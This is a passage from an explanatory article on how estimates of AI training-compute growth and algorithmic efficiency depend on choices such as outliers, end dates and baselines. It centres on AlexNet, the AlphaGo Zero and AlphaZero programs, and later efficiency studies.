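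Epoch AI left both programs out of its main frontier estimate partly because most of their compute went into simulating games. Including them cuts growth after 2018 from 4.2-fold to 3.3-fold a year and lengthens the doubling time from 5.8 to 6.9 months. They make little difference when a single straight line is fitted from 2010 to May 2024, because they fall near the middle of that period. Growth is then 5.30-fold a year without them and 5.26-fold with them.

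The same two programs can therefore make growth look faster, slower or unchanged, depending on the start and end dates the analyst chooses. If Epoch AI applied its newer count to both, they would no longer be outliers, and analysts would not have to decide how to treat them.

### How the rule for choosing systems changes the rate

Even without the Go programs, analysts get different growth rates for the same years by choosing different systems. In the 2022 study, the training compute of record-setting systems from 2009 to 2016 doubled every 7.2 months, about half the pace OpenAI found. But this estimate uses only seven data points, so it is weak evidence against OpenAI's rate.

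Epoch AI's comparison is firmer because it draws on many more models. It also ends in June 2020, so later models don't influence it:

| Models, 2010 to June 2020 | Growth per year | 90% interval | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten largest at the time of release | 6.9-fold | 5.9 to 8.0 | 4.3 |
| All notable models | 3.2-fold | 2.7 to 3.8 | 7.2 |

The intervals are far apart, so chance doesn't explain the difference. Over a decade, growth of 6.9-fold a year would multiply compute about 240 million times, and growth of 3.2-fold about 110,000 times. Compute did grow faster for the largest runs than for the rest, although the small early models in the top ten probably exaggerate the gap. When the period is extended to May 2024, the two rates are closer, at 5.3-fold and 4.1-fold a year.

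Neither rate reaches OpenAI's 11.5-fold a year. The upper limit for the top ten is 8-fold a year, a doubling time of 4.0 months. OpenAI studied the largest training runs, so the top-ten rate is the fairer comparison, though it covers a period twice as long as OpenAI's.

Sample size also biases the estimated growth rate. Sevilla and colleagues expected a larger dataset to contain more low-compute experiments from less-cited papers. Because old papers are harder to find than recent ones, these extra points would be concentrated in later years. If they were spread evenly over time, they would lower the trend line without changing its slope. For the period before deep learning, the researchers expected the uneven spread to lengthen the doubling time slightly.

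For recent years they expected a larger sample to show faster growth, because compute seemed to be growing faster in smaller experiments than in the largest ones. Epoch AI's larger 2024 sample showed slightly slower growth, but it also covered two more years, so the difference can't be attributed to sample size alone.

### The end of the series against the start

AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero are almost equally far from the middle of OpenAI's period, so an equal error in either would change the slope by nearly the same amount. Making AlphaGo Zero's compute ten times smaller lengthens the doubling time from 3.4 to 3.6 months, as does making AlexNet's ten times larger. But AlphaGo Zero's compute has a much wider plausible range, because including or excluding self-play changes it by a factor of hundreds, while no reasonable count of AlexNet's final run differs from 4.7 × 10^17 by a factor of ten.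 The choice about self-play therefore affects the 300,000-fold ratio more than anything about AlexNet does.

The fitted growth rate depends much more on when the series ends than on when it starts. In the data of Sevilla and colleagues, moving the end from December 2017 to February 2022 lengthens the doubling time from 3.7 to 5.7 months, while moving the start from 2012 to 2010 changes it by 0.1 months. In Epoch AI's data, the choice between top-ten and notable models makes an even larger difference. That choice can't explain OpenAI's 2018 result, because OpenAI's record-setting models gave almost the same rate as its full sample.

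In May 2018, OpenAI couldn't have chosen a later end date. Of the choices open to it, how to count AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero had the largest effect on the growth rate. Counting only the compute used to adjust their weights would have given a doubling time of 4.5 months, which is still faster growth than over the decade as a whole. Growth may therefore have been unusually fast in the years after AlexNet even without the Go programs, but the intervals for those five years are too wide to confirm this.

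## AlexNet as a fixed level of accuracy for measuring efficiency

Researchers also use AlexNet as a baseline by holding its accuracy fixed and measuring how little compute a later network needs to match it. A network that matches it with half the compute is twice as efficient.

### The 2020 study

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months.

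Hernandez and Brown set a target of 79.1% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, the score of a public re-implementation of AlexNet. The original network scored 81.8% on the 2012 validation images, but it averaged its predictions over ten patches per image, while Hernandez and Brown used one central patch.

They compared 16 networks, most of them from open-source code with its suggested settings, and multiplied three numbers for each:

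compute to the target = operations per training image × 1.28 million images × epochs until the network matched AlexNet

"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" reports little tuning, but smoothing the learning rate schedule had a large effect. The suggested settings cut the learning rate tenfold after 30 epochs, and many networks reached AlexNet's accuracy at exactly epoch 31. Lowering the rate smoothly let them reach it sooner, which often raised their measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. AlexNet kept its stepped schedule. This probably didn't disadvantage it much, because its target was its own final accuracy, and smoothing made no meaningful difference to the final accuracy of the other networks.

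The table lists the networks that set each new low. The dates come from OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*, a public list of efficiency records. The FLOP column converts the study's figures, counting each multiply-add as 2 FLOP.

| Network | Date | Epochs to target | Multiply-adds per image (billions) | FLOP to target | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 5.3 × 10^17 | 1 |
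| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 1.2 × 10^17 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 4.8 × 10^16 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 2.6 × 10^16 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 2.2 × 10^16 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 1.2 × 10^16 | 44 |

GoogLeNet needed more arithmetic per image than AlexNet but reached the same accuracy in far fewer epochs. ShuffleNet reduced compute mostly by needing less arithmetic per image. Newer networks weren't always more efficient. VGG-11 needed 38% more compute than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy.

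EfficientNet's figure is the least certain. Its creators supplied the epoch count as a whole number, and five epochs instead of four would cut the 44-fold gain to 35-fold. The study also leaves out the compute for the computer search that designed part of the network and for AlexNet's trial runs.

#### The count for AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown's appendix lists AlexNet at 266.1 "teraflop/s-days". A teraflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10^16 FLOP, so this would be 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, or 49 times OpenAI's 2018 figure. The unit is almost certainly a misprint for petaFLOP, because the inputs give:

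90 epochs × 1.28 million images × 0.77 billion × 3 = 2.66 × 10^17

The public list has the same amount, 3.1 teraflop/s-days. The study's software counts each multiply-add as one operation, so the total in FLOP is twice as large, at 5.3 × 10^17, which is 13% above 4.7 × 10^17. About half of the excess comes from using 1.28 million images instead of 1.2 million. The rest comes from the re-implemented network, which has 0.77 billion multiply-adds per image, compared with 0.724 billion in the layer-by-layer count. Neither the misprint nor the missing factor of 2 affects the 44-fold result, since the study counted every network the same way.

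#### The halving time

A 44-fold reduction is log2(44) = 5.46 halvings. AlexNet and EfficientNet are 84 months apart in the public list, which gives one halving every 15.4 months. A log-linear fit through all six records gives 15.8 months, so Hernandez and Brown probably got their figure of 16 months from a fit. Dating AlexNet to the end of the competition in September 2012 would shorten the 15.4 months to 14.6. All of these rates are faster than Moore's law, which would have cut costs 11-fold over seven years.

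### Whether a wasteful AlexNet inflates the gains

If AlexNet used more compute than it needed, this measure would overstate how efficient later networks were. Had AlexNet needed only a tenth of the compute, the gain would have been 4.4-fold and the halving time 39 months. OpenAI's growth trend is much less sensitive to AlexNet. A tenfold change in AlexNet's compute moves the fitted doubling time by only 0.2 months.

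Some of the compute used to train the re-implemented AlexNet was wasted. The model reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs, and the last 28 added only 0.3 percentage points. Hernandez and Brown calculate that stopping at epoch 62 would have reduced the gain from 44-fold to 30-fold. The halving time would then be about 17 months. Fitting only the five later records also gives 17 months, so including AlexNet shortens the estimated halving time by about a month.

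Hernandez and Brown think their figure is more likely too low than too high. AlexNet was the only network in the comparison whose designers had optimised it for this level of accuracy, and the re-implementation probably started from better initial weights than the original did. The larger omission is AlexNet's own efficiency gain, which the study can't measure because it takes AlexNet as its starting point. No earlier system had reached AlexNet's accuracy, and scaling up an older design to match it might have taken an enormous amount of compute. Hernandez and Brown suggest that new capabilities might represent a 100-fold efficiency gain or more.

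#### The test with ResNet-50

A second target, ResNet-50's top-5 accuracy of 92.9%, provides a check that doesn't involve AlexNet. Hernandez and Brown report that the training compute needed to reach it fell 10-fold over four years, with a halving time of 17 months. OpenAI's announcement of the study describes this rate as similar to the one for AlexNet-level accuracy.

The printed numbers are slightly inconsistent, because a 10-fold reduction over four years means a halving every 14.4 months. The public list is also inconsistent. It labels the reduction from ResNet-50 to EfficientNet-b1 as 10-fold, but its figures of 17 and 0.75 teraflop/s-days give a 23-fold reduction. The 0.75 probably omits the factor of 3 for training. If it already included that factor, EfficientNet-b1 would use only 0.24 billion multiply-adds per image, fewer than the 0.39 billion of the smaller EfficientNet-b0. Tripling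 the 0.75 makes the reduction 7.6-fold.

ResNet-50 appeared in December 2015, about 42 months before EfficientNet. Over that period, reductions of 7.6-fold, 10-fold and 23-fold give halving times of 14, 12.5 and 9 months. If AlexNet was wasteful, progress should look faster at its level of accuracy than at ResNet-50's. Neither the published halving time of 17 months nor these recalculated figures show much of that, but comparing only two networks is a weak test.

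### A later estimate for computer vision

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, replaced the fixed target with a statistical model of more than a hundred published ImageNet networks. In their model, accuracy depends on a compute budget and a data budget, and both can grow as algorithms improve. The logarithm of the effective compute budget is:

C = a + b × (year − 2012) + c × ln(compute / 4.7 × 10^17)

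AlexNet is the baseline here too, because dividing by its compute makes the last term zero for AlexNet. In the model, b represents the gain from a year of better algorithms and c represents the gain from more compute. Algorithms therefore halve the compute required every 12 × ln(2) × c / b months, which is 8.1 months with the estimated values b = 0.159 and c = 0.154. Averaging over resampled data gives 9 months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

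Erdil and Besiroglu say that the 2020 study found slower progress partly because AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target. Early networks can reach an easy target with somewhat more compute, but might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard one. Their results show that the target's difficulty matters only when it is very hard. AlexNet's top-1 accuracy (the share of images for which the network's first guess is right) was about 63%. Their model gives a halving time of 7.7 months for a target of 60%, 6.7 months for 80%, and 0.7 months for 88%, which was close to the accuracy of the best networks of the time. An easy target therefore can't explain most of the gap between the 2020 study's 16 months and their 9.

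Their other explanation is that old networks benefit from newer, faster software when they are re-implemented. This is also doubtful for a count of operations, since faster software does the same arithmetic in less time. The two studies used different networks, and Erdil and Besiroglu excluded designs found by automated search, such as EfficientNet. Their interval also includes 16 months, so the two results may not disagree.

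They also divided the gains in accuracy among algorithms, compute and data. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, algorithms account for 65% of the gain and compute for 35%. From AlexNet to ViT-e, a much larger and later network, algorithms account for 42%, compute for 44% and more data for the rest.

### Multiplying compute growth by efficiency gains

Hernandez and Brown multiplied OpenAI's 300,000-fold growth in compute by the 25-fold efficiency gain up to 2018 and got a 7.5-million-fold rise in "effective compute", which is compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. They called this the most speculative part of their paper.

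AlexNet's compute nearly cancels out of this product because it is the denominator of the growth ratio and the numerator of the efficiency ratio. If AlexNet used more compute than it needed, the first ratio is too small and the second too large by the same factor. The product is therefore close to AlphaGo Zero's compute divided by ShuffleNet v2's, which is about 6.5 million. The difference from 7.5 million comes from the study's 13% higher count for AlexNet. But this compares a Go program with an image classifier, and nobody measured how much compute a 2012 algorithm would have needed to play Go at AlphaGo Zero's level.

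Multiplying also assumes that an efficiency gain is equally large at every scale. The 25-fold gain comes from runs of 10^16 to 10^18 FLOP, while AlphaGo Zero took about 10^23. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on language models by comparing the transformer with the LSTM, an older design. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at an easy target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one that required more compute. Smaller improvements, such as better optimisers, gave about the same gain at every scale, but a set of changes whose separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold gave only 7.9-fold when combined.

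The choice of baseline affects the measured rate of progress, even if every measurement is correct. In an extrapolation by Gundlach and colleagues, the efficiency of successive mixture-of-experts transformers grows 63% a year relative to the LSTM but is always twice that of an ordinary transformer, so measured progress against the ordinary transformer is zero. An efficiency trend measured from AlexNet could have the same problem if later designs gain more at larger scales. The evidence for this is still thin, because the experiments used small models and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the results to runs thousands of times larger.

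*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that the usual formula, capability = algorithms × compute, is wrong for this reason. In the extreme alternative it describes, better algorithms help only when there is enough training compute to use them. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's economic effects, uses effective compute but calls it a simplification.

### What recent work uses instead

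OpenAI invited researchers to submit new records to its public list, but EfficientNet remains the last entry at AlexNet's level, and OpenAI last updated the list in June 2020. Research has since moved to language models, with several different targets:

- *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) uses a fixed level of language-modelling performance.
- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a general capability level from many benchmarks and finds the models that reach it with the least compute. It also does the reverse, holding compute fixed and measuring the rise in capability.
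- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses scores on a published index of model capability.
- *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks the price of running a model that achieves a given benchmark score, then removes the effects of cheaper hardware and competition. It measures the cost of using models, not of training them.
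- Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), analyses the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed prediction error as fast as possible.

The speedrun is the closest modern equivalent of the AlexNet target. The table compares the results, including the central estimate from Epoch AI's newsletter for the Rosetta Stone method.

| Fixed target | Efficiency gain per year | Halving time (months) |
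|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's accuracy, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7-fold | 16 |
| NanoGPT speedrun | 1.6-fold | 17 |
| Language-modelling performance, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8-fold | 8 |
| Price of a benchmark score | 3-fold | 7.5 |
| Capability level from many benchmarks | 6-fold | 4.6 |
| Capability index | 60-fold | 2 |

The two slowest rates come from the measures that keep the training data fixed. OpenAI's list allowed only ImageNet images for the vision targets, and every speedrun entry trains on the same text. The other measures also let developers improve their data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that better data may account for most of the measured gains. Some models also learn from the outputs of a larger model, whose own training compute usually isn't counted. DistilBERT, for example, kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, which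 would look like a more than 30-fold gain in efficiency.

The newsletter's best guess is that efficiency across all of training improves 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. Because language models' training compute grows 5-fold a year, effective compute would then grow 50-fold a year. But if some of the efficiency gain appears only because training runs keep growing, a developer whose runs stayed the same size would gain less than 10-fold a year from better software.
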